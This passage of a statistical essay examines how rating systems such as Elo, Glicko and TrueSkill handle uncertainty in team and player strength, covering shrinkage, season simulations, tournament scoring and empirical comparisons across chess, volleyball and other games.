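In chess, the forecaster has to shrink the rating gaps. FIFA's gaps were too small, so the fitted scale stretches them by a factor of about 1.45. This raises the 200-point favourite's chance of winning from 58% to 66% in the table.

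The cause is the slow start described earlier. A rating covers about 63% of the distance from its starting value to its proper level in 4*s*/*K* matches, where *s* is the scale of the Elo curve, about 261 points for FIFA. *K* is 5 or 10 for friendlies, so a team that played nothing else would need 104 to 208 matches. By 2024, six years after FIFA adopted the system, 80% of teams had not played enough matches to cover that 63%. Weak teams' ratings adjust most slowly because these teams rarely qualify for the tournaments where *K* is large.

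The right amount of stretching also changed as the ratings spread out. Szczecinski tried updating the scale during the test period with a rule much like Elo's own. After each match, the rule increases the stretching if favourites scored better than forecast over the last 100 or so matches. The average stretching was then about 1.3 instead of 1.45, and the log score was 0.891 instead of 0.893. The difference is again too small to be conclusive, but the updating adds almost no work and protects against an outdated factor.

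### Shrinking the strengths

Rescaling treats the ratings as given. A forecaster who has the results can instead estimate new strengths and build the shrinkage into the estimate. Ridge regression does this by maximising

$$\ell(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_p)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2,$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the results, $\lambda_i$ is the strength of team *i*, and κ sets how hard the penalty pulls every strength towards zero. The solution is the peak of the posterior under a normal prior with variance 1/κ, so the method keeps the prior but drops the spread.

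Choosing κ usually means refitting the model many times on parts of the data. Varin and Firth (2024) avoid this in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* by taking every pair of games that share a team and counting how often that team got the same result in both. If all teams were equally strong, the results would match half the time. The more often they match, the more the strengths must differ.

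Suppose 20 teams have each played ten games, with no draws and no home advantage. Each team has 45 pairs of games, which makes 900 pairs in all. If the results match in 495 pairs and differ in 405, then

$$\tau=\frac{495-405}{900}=0.1,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1-2\sin(\pi\tau/2)}{\sin(\pi\tau/2)}=4.4.$$

The strengths then have a standard deviation of 1/√4.4, or 0.48, on a scale where the luck in one game has a standard deviation of 1. This is about 133 Elo points. The formula assumes the normal win curve. For small data sets, Varin and Firth add one matching and one differing imaginary pair per team. In their simulations, the shortcut's forecasts were as good as those from repeated refitting.

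They tested it on 28 seasons of the English Premier League, or 10,640 matches. For each season they fitted the strengths after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 rounds and forecast the remaining matches. After 10 or 15 rounds, ordinary maximum likelihood very often forecast worse than a rule that ignored the teams and always gave 46% to a home win, 25% to a draw and 29% to an away win. Ridge regression did substantially better than maximum likelihood, especially early in the season. It also typically beat a standard bias correction that shrinks the strengths less. This is strong evidence across many seasons for shrinkage, although they forecast the rest of each season from one fit, not next week's matches from updated strengths.

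Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, fit strengths by maximum likelihood, then shrink them. Their rule extends the regression to the mean described earlier to account for errors that teams share. To estimate those errors, they simulate new seasons from the fitted model, refit the model to each one and measure how much the strengths vary.

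They fitted the model to half the games of one season and predicted the other half:

| | NFL, 2016 | NBA, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Games per team in the full season | 16 | 82 |
| Reduction in squared error for win percentages | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Reduction in Brier score for single games | 9.2% | less than 1% |

Shrinkage matters most when records are short, as the regression argument predicts. But the evidence covers only one season per league, and the baseline, maximum likelihood, is weak. The Cleveland Browns won only one game in 2016, so one half of the season had no Browns win. Maximum likelihood fitted to that half gave them almost no chance in any game of the other half, including the one they won. Much milder shrinkage would also have avoided that mistake.

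FIDE's two imaginary draws for newcomers are a simple version of the same idea. Sonas noticed that first ratings were too spread out and suggested the draws more than a decade before FIDE adopted them. From 2010 to 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. FIDE's advisers thought the choice of imaginary opponent looked arbitrary and left the formula alone. The later choice of 1800 as the opponents' rating came from simulations of which value would have worked best.

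A ridge forecast still omits the averaging over uncertainty. In the 20-team example, the gap between two strengths has a standard deviation of roughly 0.43 after ten games. Averaging over that uncertainty would lower a 70% forecast to about 68.5%, a small correction compared with the one shrinkage has already made.

### A newcomer and a veteran with the same rating

A single scale factor adjusts equal ratings by the same amount, even when one is less reliable than the other. Suppose the true strengths in a chess pool average 1500, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and a veteran and a newcomer are both rated 1700. The rating error has a standard deviation of 40 points for the veteran and 200 for the newcomer. The veteran's expected strength is then 1692, and the newcomer's is 1600.

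The table compares forecasts for three games. In the first two, the opponent's strength is known to be exactly 1500. The common factor of 1.47 makes the forecasts for those two games right on average.

| Game | Elo formula | One factor for everyone | Each strength shrunk separately | Averaged over the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran beats the 1500 player | 76% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| Newcomer beats the 1500 player | 76% | 69% | 64% | 62% |
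| Veteran beats newcomer | 50% | 50% | 63% | 61% |

In the first two games, the common factor cuts the average log-score loss from 0.023 to 0.009 per game, improving the newcomer's forecast but making the veteran's worse. It has no effect in the third game, because multiplying a gap of zero leaves it at zero.

Shrinking each strength separately comes within two percentage points of the best forecast in every game. This requires knowing how reliable each rating is. Ridge regression gets this information from the results, since its penalty shrinks strengths based on short records more than those based on long ones. A forecaster who has only FIDE's list can use the published *K* as a rough guide to reliability.

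A different problem is that some newcomers' ratings are wrong in a predictable direction. *Elo Rating System* (Viswanath, 2016) used a large database of chess games to compare juniors with adults born in the 1970s. Against higher-rated opponents, juniors scored about 10 percentage points more than the Elo formula predicted, while adults rated below 2000 scored roughly as predicted. Juniors who improve faster than their ratings rise would produce this difference, but its size is uncertain because Viswanath didn't separate the games by the opponent's age.

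Neither a common factor nor shrinkage is designed to correct the ratings of underrated juniors. Shrinkage pulls a strong junior's rating down towards the average when it is already too low. A larger rating deviation doesn't help much either, because it widens the uncertainty around the rating without moving the rating itself. The forecaster has to add points for juniors. Near an even game, scoring 10 percentage points above expectation corresponds to about 70 Elo points.

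## When does the spread around a win probability matter?

A posterior distribution gives a forecaster an average win probability and a spread around it. The spread matters when several games depend on the same unknown strength, as in a playoff series, a league season or a knockout tournament, but it doesn't change the forecast of a single game.

Suppose two teams each have a 75% forecast for their next game. The first has a record long enough that its chance of winning is almost certainly close to 75%. The second is the team that has won eight of its ten games. Its posterior averages 75% but puts a 12% probability on values below 60%. If both teams win or both lose, their forecasts get the same score, because a scoring rule uses only the stated 75% and the result. Over thousands of unrelated games like these, both kinds of team would win about 75% of the time.

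### Games that share a strength

Now suppose the second team plays two more games against opponents of the same standard. If its chance of winning each game is *p*, its chance of winning both is *p*². The forecaster doesn't know *p*, so they average *p*² over the posterior:

$$E(p^2)=[E(p)]^2+\text{Var}(p)=0.5625+0.0144=0.577.$$

The right forecast for winning both games is 57.7%, while squaring 75% gives 56.3%. The difference is the variance of the posterior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, show that forecasting one game requires only the posterior mean, forecasting two also requires the variance, and each further game requires one more moment of the posterior.

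Laplace's rule gives the same answer when applied one game at a time. The chance of winning the first game is 9/12. A win makes the record nine out of eleven and raises the next forecast to 10/13, or 76.9%, so the chance of winning both games is 9/12 × 10/13, or 57.7%. A loss would lower the next forecast to 69.2%. The games would be independent if the team's strength were known, but because it isn't, the first result changes the forecast for the second.

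| Event | Chance known to be 75% | 75% on average, after 8 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the next game | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Wins the next two | 56.3% | 57.7% |
| Loses the next two | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| Wins the next four | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Wins a best-of-three series | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Standard deviation of wins in the next 20 games | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Spread around a win probability *p* makes a winning streak more likely but makes a favourite less likely to win a series. The chance of winning four games in a row is *p*⁴, which rises faster as *p* grows, so being stronger than expected raises a team's chance of a streak more than being weaker lowers it. The chance of winning a best-of-three series is *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which rises more slowly as *p* grows above 50%. A strong favourite already wins most series, so being stronger than expected raises its chances less than being weaker lowers them.

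The spread matters most for rare events. In an example from Polson and Zantedeschi, four components each have a 10% chance of failing. If that 10% is exact, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the shared chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, all four fail together more than six times as often. The same arithmetic applies to an outsider who needs four upsets in a row.

### Cornell against Quinnipiac

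The college hockey series described earlier shows both effects of uncertainty in one real forecast. Whelan and Wodon calculated Cornell's chances against Quinnipiac in three ways. The last column gives the forecast the series would have if the games were independent, each with the single-game probability in the same row.

| Method | One game | Best-of-three series | Series if games were independent |
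|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable strengths (plug-in) | 81.7% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Normal approximation to the posterior | 80.0% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Importance sampling | about 81.7% | about 89.7% | about 91.2% |

With the normal approximation, the series forecast drops by 2.9 percentage points. About half of the drop comes from the lower single-game probability, which alone would reduce the forecast to 89.6%. The rest comes from the same uncertain strength gap applying to every game. If Cornell lost the first game, its chance in the second would fall from 80% to about 75%, because the loss would suggest that the gap was smaller than it had seemed.

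Importance sampling removes the first half of the drop but not the second. It raises the single-game forecast because the exact posterior puts more weight on larger gaps in strength, and in this match-up the increase happens to offset the 1.7 points lost by averaging. With other records, the forecast could be higher or lower than the plug-in value.

The reweighted posterior has nearly the same average as the plug-in forecast, but by a rough calculation its standard deviation is still around nine percentage points. That spread lowers the forecast chance of winning the series by about 1.5 percentage points.

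The difference is more noticeable from Quinnipiac's side. Its chance of winning the series is 8.9% with fixed strengths, 10.3% with importance sampling and 11.8% with the normal approximation. Whelan and Wodon are concerned that fixed strengths can make unlikely results look too unlikely. We can't tell from one series which of the three estimates was best.

### Simulating a season

Seasons and tournaments have too many possible outcomes to work through by formula, so forecasters simulate them. To include the uncertainty in strength, each run has two steps:

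1. Draw one complete set of strengths from the joint posterior.
2. Play all the remaining games with those strengths, following the competition's rules for who meets whom and who qualifies.

The forecast for any event is the share of runs in which it happens. Whelan and Wodon proposed this method for the Pairwise Probability Matrix, a public tool that estimates each college hockey team's chance of reaching the national tournament. The version of the tool they described kept each team's strength the same in all 20,000 runs.

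The strengths have to stay the same throughout a run. Drawing new ones before each game would make the games independent again, and the team with eight wins in ten would win its next two in 56.3% of runs. The strengths of all teams also have to be drawn jointly, so that if one college league is stronger than expected in a run, all of its teams benefit.

A "cold" simulation keeps ratings fixed, while in a "hot" simulation each simulated result changes the ratings for later games in that run. Matter of Stats' *Blowing Hot and Cold About Simulations* defines the two terms and notes that little academic writing covers the choice between them. FiveThirtyEight ran its sports forecasts hot, as Paine explains for ice hockey in *How my NHL Elo ratings and forecast*. Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work* describes a current NFL model that also runs hot.

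A team wins more often in simulation runs where it is strong, so a win early in a run is a reason to expect more wins later in that run. Hot simulation therefore updates the estimate of a team's strength after each simulated game, even though a simulated win is random and gives no new information about the real team. xocelyk (2023) explains this in *Run your simulations hot* with a game played with two coins of unknown bias. The program should update its estimates of the biases after each simulated toss, before simulating the next one.

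Updating the win probability after every simulated game is equivalent to drawing *p* once per run and keeping it fixed, if both are done exactly. For the team that won eight of ten games, both methods give two wins in 57.7% of runs when the updates use Laplace's rule.

Hot Elo simulations are only approximately equivalent because they use a fixed *K*, while the right update size depends on the forecaster's uncertainty. Paine's hockey model uses a *K* of 6. The table shows approximate results for an average team playing 82 games against average opponents, ignoring home advantage and the model's adjustment for winning margins.

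| Simulation | Standard deviation of wins | Chance of 50 wins or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, with the rating treated as exact | 4.5 | 3% |
| Hot, with a *K* of 6 | 6.2 | 8% |
| Strength drawn once per run, with a standard deviation of 36 Elo points | 6.2 | 8% |
| Strength drawn once per run, with a standard deviation of 60 Elo points | 8.4 | 16% |

The average is 41 wins in every row, so readers could not tell from a table of expected wins which method the forecaster used, but the chance of an exceptional season changes about fivefold. A *K* of 6 has roughly the same effect as a preseason uncertainty of 36 points. If the real uncertainty is 60 points, the hot simulation is much better than the cold one but still too confident. A single *K* also treats a team with a new squad like a team that hardly changed over the summer.

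Whelan and Wodon point out that hot simulation, which updates ratings within each run, would capture the dependence between games but not the effect of averaging over an uneven spread of win probabilities. The first game of each run would still use the plug-in forecast. They also note that refitting their model after every simulated game would take a lot of computing.

A simulation that draws team strengths once per run needs a realistic estimate of their uncertainty. Basketball-Reference simulated the 2010 NBA season by predicting each team's strength from earlier seasons and adding a random error with a standard deviation of 3.082 points per game. A regression in *How much of an NBA team's won-loss record is from skill* (Gelman, 2025) suggests that a team wins about 3% more of its games for each extra point of average margin. An error of one standard deviation therefore changes a team's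 season total by about seven wins, compared with about four and a half for luck in the games themselves.

However, 3.082 appears to be the typical gap between the formula's prediction and the margin a team later recorded. That margin already includes a season's luck, and simulating the games adds luck again. If luck moves the margin of one game by about 14 points, it moves the season average by about 1.5 points, and the uncertainty in true strength is closer to 2.7 points than to 3.1. For college basketball, EvanMiya's *Preseason Ceiling and Floor Team Outcomes* goes further by giving each team its own uncertainty in 10,000 simulated seasons.

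Real changes in a team's strength are separate from uncertainty about its current strength. Silver Bulletin's model also simulates quarterback injuries, benchings and coaching changes. A simulation that draws strengths once should add such changes separately. It shouldn't also apply Elo updates after each game as a way of learning about strength, because the updates would double-count uncertainty that the draw already covers.

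### Scoring a tournament forecast

A season or tournament forecast gives each team a probability for every finishing position, so scoring it takes more than a rule for single games. Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, extend the ranked probability score to this case. Their tournament rank probability score (TRPS) is

$$\text{TRPS}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R-1}(O_{rt}-X_{rt})^2,$$

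where *T* is the number of teams and *R* the number of possible ranks. $X_{rt}$ is the forecast probability that team *t* finishes in rank *r* or better, and $O_{rt}$ is 1 if it did and 0 if not. Teams can share a rank. The 2018 football World Cup had 32 teams but only seven ranks, because teams knocked out in the same round before the semi-finals tied. Forecasters can also weight the ranks, for example to count only the prediction of the champion.

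In one of Ekstrøm and colleagues' examples, four teams compete for first place, second place and a shared third. One forecaster is certain that team 1 will win and team 2 will come second. Another gives team 1 a 70% chance of winning and team 2 a 50% chance of coming second. A third gives every team the same chances.

| Result | Confident | Cautious | All teams alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 wins, team 2 second | 0 | 0.063 | 0.219 |
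| Team 2 wins, team 1 second | 0.250 | 0.213 | 0.219 |

Ekstrøm and colleagues then simulated tournaments with the Bradley–Terry model. They compared the best possible forecast, calculated from the true strengths, with a forecast that treats all teams alike and one that treats the true ranking as certain to be the final order. For 16 teams whose strengths had a standard deviation of about 174 Elo points, the average scores were:

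| Forecast | Knockout tournament | Each team plays every other once |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.111 | 0.075 |
| All teams alike | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| True ranking treated as certain | 0.188 | 0.11 |

In the knockout tournament, a forecaster who knew the teams' exact order of strength and was certain they would finish in that order did worse than one who knew nothing about them. Luck has so much influence over a few games that certainty about the final order leads to large errors. The ranking was useful in the longer format, where stronger teams had more games in which to show their strength.

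Ekstrøm and colleagues also scored real forecasts of the 2018 World Cup. A model based on bookmakers' odds scored 0.086, a machine-learning model 0.089, a Bradley–Terry model that used Elo ratings as strengths 0.101, and a forecast that treated all teams alike 0.120. A weighted log score reversed the order of the first two. They suggest that the Elo ratings may have adapted too slowly. The comparison can't show whether allowing for uncertainty would have helped, since no model was scored both with and without it. Even a perfect forecast's score varied by about 0.02 between simulated 32-team knockouts, so a gap of 0.003 in one World Cup is weak evidence about which model is better.

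The TRPS only partly measures whether a forecast's spread is realistic. Drawing team strengths once per simulation run changes each team's chance of reaching each rank, which the score does measure. But it scores each team separately and adds up the results, so correlations between teams don't affect it. For example, two forecasts that give every team the same chance of reaching each rank get the same TRPS, even if only one of them treats two teams from the same league as likely to do well or badly together. Distinguishing them would require scoring a joint event, such as the number of semi-finalists from that league.

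### Does averaging always win?

For forecasts of two or more games, Polson and Zantedeschi claim that the posterior average has a better expected score than a plug-in forecast, which treats the posterior mean as the true win probability. They write that this holds under any strictly proper scoring rule and for every possible true strength. If that were right, averaging would never worsen a forecaster's expected score.

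The claim fails in a simple case. Take a team that has played no games, a uniform prior on its win probability, and a forecast of its next two results. The plug-in forecast is 50% for each game, which gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 25%. Averaging over the prior gives one third to two wins, one third to two losses and one sixth to each of the mixed sequences. The expected log scores are:

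| True chance of winning each game | Plug-in | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.386 | 1.445 |
| 90% | 1.386 | 1.223 |
| Average over the uniform prior | 1.386 | 1.330 |

The plug-in forecast is better whenever the true chance lies between about 29% and 71%. If the true chance is 50%, the plug-in forecast is the true distribution, so no other forecast can match its expected score under a strictly proper rule, and none dominates it in this case. After one game, the plug-in forecast still has a better expected score for a team with a true chance of 50% (1.504 against 1.517).

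The proof wrongly treats the averaged forecast as the true distribution of the results. That holds on average over the prior but not for each particular strength. The correct claim is only that averaging has the better expected score if the strengths vary as the prior assumes.

The quality of the prior therefore matters. Team strengths in baseball have a spread of roughly 40 Elo points, so almost every team wins between 35% and 65% of its games against average opponents. Averaging over a uniform prior would do worse than giving both teams a 50% chance in every game. A prior that matched the league would avoid this.

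When the prior is reasonable, the gain from averaging over uncertainty in strength grows with the number of games in the forecast. Polson and Zantedeschi give an example with two successes in five trials and a prior worth one extra trial. The probability that the next two trials both fail is 34.0% with the plug-in forecast and 37.5% with averaging, and averaging improves the expected log score by 0.0026. For four failures in a row, the improvement is about 0.021, eight times as large.

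### Should a win probability have an error bar?

Forecasters could publish "75%, give or take 12 points" instead of "75%". The discussion *Ranges of Probabilities* uses two invented election forecasters to show the disagreement over whether to publish such ranges. Alice gives a candidate a 36.5% chance, and Bob gives a range of 30% to 43%. Alice objects that if Bob had to offer a bet and let her choose either side, he would set the odds at the middle of his range, which is also 36.5%. Bob replies that he wants to show how unsure he is of that number.

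Alice is right about a single event. Bob's range adds information only if something else depends on the same unknown quantity, such as a second game or a revised forecast after new results. Two teams can both have a 50% forecast, one based on information worth ten games and the other on 56. If each then wins ten games in a row, the first team's forecast should rise to 75% and the second's to about 58%.

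Gelman shows how to estimate such a figure from betting odds. About 30 games into the 2023–24 NBA season, the odds for the rest of the season were roughly a weighted average of the preseason odds (65%) and the team's record so far (35%). The preseason odds therefore carried about as much information as 30 × 65/35, or 56, games. The Detroit Pistons began with an expected win rate of 34%, and with 56 games' worth of information, the standard deviation around that rate is about six percentage points.

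Detroit also shows the limits of using one figure for a whole league. It won only 6.7% of its games in that first stretch. The weights imply that it would win 24% of its remaining games, but bettors expected 17%. They may have been less sure about Detroit than about other teams, or they may have known things its record didn't show. Gelman's calculation also uses a single season and treats each team's games as independent.

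A range can also discourage readers from trusting decimal places. Gelman's *Is it meaningful to talk about a probability* (2012) describes an election forecast in which a shift of 0.1 percentage points in a candidate's expected vote share changes the win probability by 2.5 points. Stating that probability to a tenth of a point would imply knowing the vote share to a few thousandths of a point. In an even game between two Elo-rated teams, one percentage point of win probability corresponds to about seven rating points. The error of a typical rating with a *K* of 20 is 42 points, so whole percentages are precise enough.

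Readers can misread error bars. A 75% win probability already includes the uncertainty in the model, so a bettor who treats "75%, give or take 12 points" as a weaker forecast and adjusts it towards 50% would be too cautious. The range also covers only the uncertainty inside the model, so it doesn't allow for a wrong win curve or an injury missing from its data.

### Can error bars be scored?

Results from unrelated games can't test the error bar on a win probability, because forecasts with the same average get the same score whatever their range. It is also hard to tell from these results how far a forecaster is from the true probabilities. According to *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), tournament scores can be used to compare two forecasters' errors, because luck adds the same expected amount to both scores. Whether anyone can estimate one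 forecaster's error alone is, in the paper's words, "a deep question". One method works under a particular model, but its assumptions are hard to check.

Several games played at the same underlying strength can test the spread around a win probability. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many teams exactly a 75% chance in every game, and another gives them all the posterior of the team that won eight of ten. If the second is right, telling them apart by log score, with an expected difference of two standard deviations, takes about 2,900 teams playing two games each. Using each team's total wins over 20 games, it takes only about 55 teams, or 1,100 games, because the two forecasters expect those totals to have standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.0 wins.

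Changes in a forecast provide another check. Gelman (2026), in a post about the New York Knicks, discusses the rule that today's win probability should equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. The error bar also implies how large the changes should be. For the team with eight wins in ten, the forecast should rise about two points after a win and fall about six after a loss. If a forecaster publishes wide ranges but barely changes the forecasts after new results, the ranges are inconsistent with the updates.

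An error bar is usually most useful on a team's or player's estimated strength, where forecasters can use it to decide how quickly to update the rating and as a direct input to simulations. For a single game, the average win probability is enough. For a series or a season, a forecaster can publish the probabilities of outcomes such as winning the series or finishing with at least 50 wins. These probabilities already include the spread, and anyone can score them against results.

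## Do forecasts with posterior uncertainty beat point estimates on real results?

The cleanest test would be to fit one model and forecast the same games twice, once from a single best estimate of each strength and once by averaging over the posterior. Few published studies do this. Most compare whole rating systems, which differ in several ways. Glicko, for example, uses the rating deviation (RD) both to decide how far a result moves a rating and to shrink the rating gap in a forecast. If Glicko beats Elo, either use of the RD could be the reason.

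All the log scores below use natural logarithms, so always saying 50% scores 0.693.

### Chess against a well-tuned Elo

Glickman judged Glicko's forecasts by log score in the 1999 paper that introduced the system. A later, larger test shows how much the result depends on which version of Elo is compared with Glicko. *Comparing Predictive Performance Of Chess Ratings With The PlayerRatings Package* (Stephenson, 2012) used about 1.8 million games among 54,205 players from 1999 to 2009. Stephenson ran each system on the games up to 2005, then used the 2006 games to tune the settings of every system except a version of Elo that used FIDE's own *K* values. After updating the ratings with the 2006 games, Stephenson forecast the 2007 games, which had not been used for tuning. Forecasts for each year used the ratings from the end of the previous year.

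Stephenson reports the scores on a scale where guessing gets 100. Converted to ordinary log scores, they are:

| System | 2006 (tuning year) | 2007 (untouched) |
|---|---|---|
| Sticko (Stephenson's extension of Glicko) | 0.6146 | 0.6230 |
| Glicko | 0.6154 | 0.6240 |
| Elo, *K* of 32 for a player's first 30 games, then 26 | 0.6164 | 0.6240 |
| Elo, *K* of 32 up to a rating of 2300, then 26 | 0.6163 | 0.6241 |
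| Elo, *K* of 27 for everyone | 0.6171 | 0.6247 |
| Elo, FIDE's *K* values at the time | 0.6196 | 0.6264 |

In 2007, Glicko beat the FIDE version of Elo by 0.0024 per game and the version with a single *K* by 0.0008. It beat the version that lowers *K* after 30 games by only 0.00006. Lowering *K* with experience crudely allows for uncertainty by letting results move a newcomer's rating further than a veteran's. The test therefore gives some support to using uncertainty in the updates, but the rest of Glicko's method added almost nothing.

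The FIDE version did badly mainly because its *K* was too low. Stephenson raised *K* by 5 for players with at least 30 games, which closed more than 90% of the gap to Glicko. Stephenson recommended that change to FIDE, along with a second official rating that isn't based on Elo.

Glicko led the version of Elo that lowers *K* with experience by 0.0010 in 2006, far more than in 2007. Overfitting explains little of the drop, because a handful of settings can hardly overfit well over 100,000 games. The lead seems to vary from year to year.

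The earlier calculations imply a small gain for established players. The top ten players on Glicko's January 2007 list had RDs between 46 and 66. When both players have an RD of 50, averaging over the uncertainty improves the expected log score for a 200-point favourite by only about 0.0002.

### What the chess contests rewarded

Sticko is a variant of the system with which Stephenson won the FIDE/Deloitte Chess Rating Challenge, a Kaggle contest to find a practical replacement for FIDE's ratings. It beat plain Glicko by 0.0009 in 2007, which is more than Glicko's lead over Elo with a single *K*. Most of what it adds to Glicko isn't a better treatment of uncertainty. Each month Sticko moves a player's rating 2% of the way towards the average rating of that month's opponents, whatever the results. A player rated 2400 whose opponents average 2500 gains two points from this rule. The rule helps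 because tournaments tend to pair players of similar strength, so the strength of a player's opponents is evidence of the player's own strength.

Another entry came from the inventor of Glicko. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, describes a system that makes two main changes to the original:

- It runs each month's update twice. The second run uses the opponents' ratings from the first, so a win over someone who had an excellent month counts for more.
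- If a player's results exceed expectations by more than 1.96 standard deviations, it raises the player's RD from before the month and calculates the ratings again.

In Glickman's worked example, a player rated 2075 with a rating deviation (RD) of 120 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated about 200 points higher. The second rule raises the RD to 153, so the player ends the month at 2330 instead of 2265.

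Glickman writes that repeating the update improved the forecasts substantially but doesn't report scores with and without each part. The best starting RD was 250 for everyone, whether a player had no rating or a FIDE rating based on at least 30 games. Glickman also found that quite different starting RDs gave nearly the same score, so a good contest score is weak evidence that a system's RDs measure its players' uncertainty well.

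Glickman also left out features that slightly improved the forecasts. One raised a player's RD after terrible results as well as excellent ones, which would have made a struggling player's rating fall faster. He thought this would be a political mistake.

### Competitors with short records

Uncertainty should matter more when competitors have played less. Women's beach volleyball is a good place to look, because a team is a pair of players and pairs often break up. Glickman, Hennessy and Bent, in *A Comparison of Rating Systems for Competitive Women's Beach Volleyball*, used 12,241 international matches among 1,087 pairs, or about 23 matches per pair. Of these pairs, 243 played only once. The researchers rated the pairs every three months from 2007 and scored the forecasts for 2013 and 2014:

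| System | Log score | Wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, one *K* for everyone | 0.6108 | 31.8% |
| Glicko | 0.6040 | 31.9% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.6038 | 31.9% |
| Sticko, with a bonus for each match played | 0.5965 | 31.0% |

(The published scores are about 0.26, which makes sense only in base-10 logarithms. Calibrated forecasts that pick the wrong winner 32% of the time can't average below 0.44 in natural logarithms.)

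Glicko improved on Elo by 0.0068, about nine times its improvement over Elo with a single *K* in the 2007 chess games. The two systems picked winners equally well, so the whole gain came from better probabilities. Glicko-2's separate volatility for each pair added only 0.0002.

Glickman and colleagues chose each system's settings to minimise the score on these same matches, which gives systems with more settings a slight advantage. If the two years include about 2,700 matches, one useless extra setting would improve the average score by about 0.0002.

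The weak baseline is a bigger concern, because Elo had to use the same *K* for a pair's second match as for its five-hundredth. The chess results suggest that a *K* that falls with experience would close some of the gap, but the study didn't include one. Sticko's further gain of 0.0075 over Glicko also comes from additional assumptions, including the bonus, which raises a pair's rating for competing even if it loses.

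Glicko didn't eliminate overconfidence either. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten groups, the strongest favourites won less often than forecast under all four systems. Elo had the worst calibration overall.

The researchers also tested the rankings from the end of 2014 on 783 matches in 2015, this time counting only wrong picks. The official ranking, which awards points for finishing positions in tournaments, got 279 matches wrong. Elo got 270 wrong, Glicko 257 and Sticko 246. The systems weren't tuned on these matches, so tuning couldn't have inflated their results. But Glicko's 13-match lead over Elo could plausibly be luck. The study tested each system only against the official ranking, and only Sticko's lead over that ranking was statistically significant.

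### Eight large collections of games

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) used Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill to forecast each game in eight datasets from the games before it. The datasets include professional tennis, online chess and Go, and the board game renju. The largest esports dataset has 427,042 StarCraft matches among 22,056 players. Another has results between types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, and another has human judges' preferences between pairs of answers from language models.

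| Collection | Average games per competitor | Elo's log score | Glicko's gain over Elo | TrueSkill's gain over Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | +0.0024 | −0.0115 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | −0.0061 | +0.0044 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | +0.0010 | +0.0033 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | +0.0068 | +0.0122 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | +0.0042 | +0.0083 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | −0.0036 | −0.0026 |
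| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.6898 | +0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.6607 | +0.0005 | −0.0004 |

Glicko beat Elo on six of the eight collections, and TrueSkill beat Elo on five. The margins were small, and some of the losses were as large as the gains. TrueSkill did worst on StarCraft, although Microsoft designed the system for online games. Another Bayesian system, TrueSkill2, gave the worst forecasts in the women's tennis test by Duffield and colleagues, described earlier.

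Tang and colleagues' paper is better known for finding that Elo usually forecasts better than more flexible models when competitors have played few games. This held even though their tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model, which Elo assumes, on all eight collections of data. The more flexible models allow cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. The most flexible one predicts from the past win rate between the two players, and on StarCraft it scored 0.6753, not much better than guessing.

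Elo can beat more flexible models when games are scarce because it has fewer values to estimate. For StarCraft, it needs 22,056 ratings, while a table of win rates between all pairs of players needs about 243 million entries, and the dataset has fewer than half a million games. Elo gets some match-ups wrong, but it learns from fewer games. On datasets where each competitor had played thousands of games, the flexible models sometimes overtook it.

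This result supports simple models with one strength per player, but it isn't evidence against tracking uncertainty, because Glicko and TrueSkill also give each player a single strength. Tang and colleagues treat the three systems as variants of one family and don't try to explain the differences between them.

Two details of the set-up affect the comparison:

- The size of Elo's updates shrinks as the whole collection grows, at the same rate for everyone. Someone who joins late therefore gets the same small updates as a veteran, which handicaps Elo against systems that start every newcomer with a high RD.
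- The formulas for Glicko and TrueSkill leave out the step that widens a player's uncertainty over time. An average Scrabble player, after about 200 even games, would have a Glicko RD of about 25. Each result would then move the rating as if *K* were 3.5, too little to follow a real change in strength.

The second detail may explain why Glicko lost on Scrabble, but it can't fully explain the renju result, because TrueSkill has the same flaw and still beat Elo there. Tang and colleagues also chose each system's settings using the same games they scored it on, but this should matter little with so many games and so few settings.

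### Tests closer to the question

One study changes little except the treatment of uncertainty, although it uses match statistics instead of team or player strengths. *Approximate Bayesian Binary and Ordinal Regression with Structured Uncertainty in the Inputs* (Dimitriev and Štrumbelj, 2016) starts from a common way to forecast basketball games, which is to average each team's shooting, rebounds and turnovers so far, then use a regression to turn the averages into a win probability. The regression treats those averages as exact, even though they are very noisy after only three games.

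The method replaces each average with a posterior distribution. It draws one plausible set of statistics for the whole training season, fits the regression to that set, draws plausible statistics for the two teams in the next game, and calculates a win probability. It repeats this many times and averages the probabilities to get the forecast.

They trained on one season and forecast the next, for 12 pairs of NBA seasons and four pairs in each of five football leagues. The method beat the ordinary regression on Brier score in basketball and on the ranked probability score (RPS) in football. Two patterns in the results fit the theory well. In their football charts, the gains are largest at the start of each season and shrink as matches accumulate, and they report the same for basketball. The advantage was also more convincing in football, where teams play fewer matches in a season.

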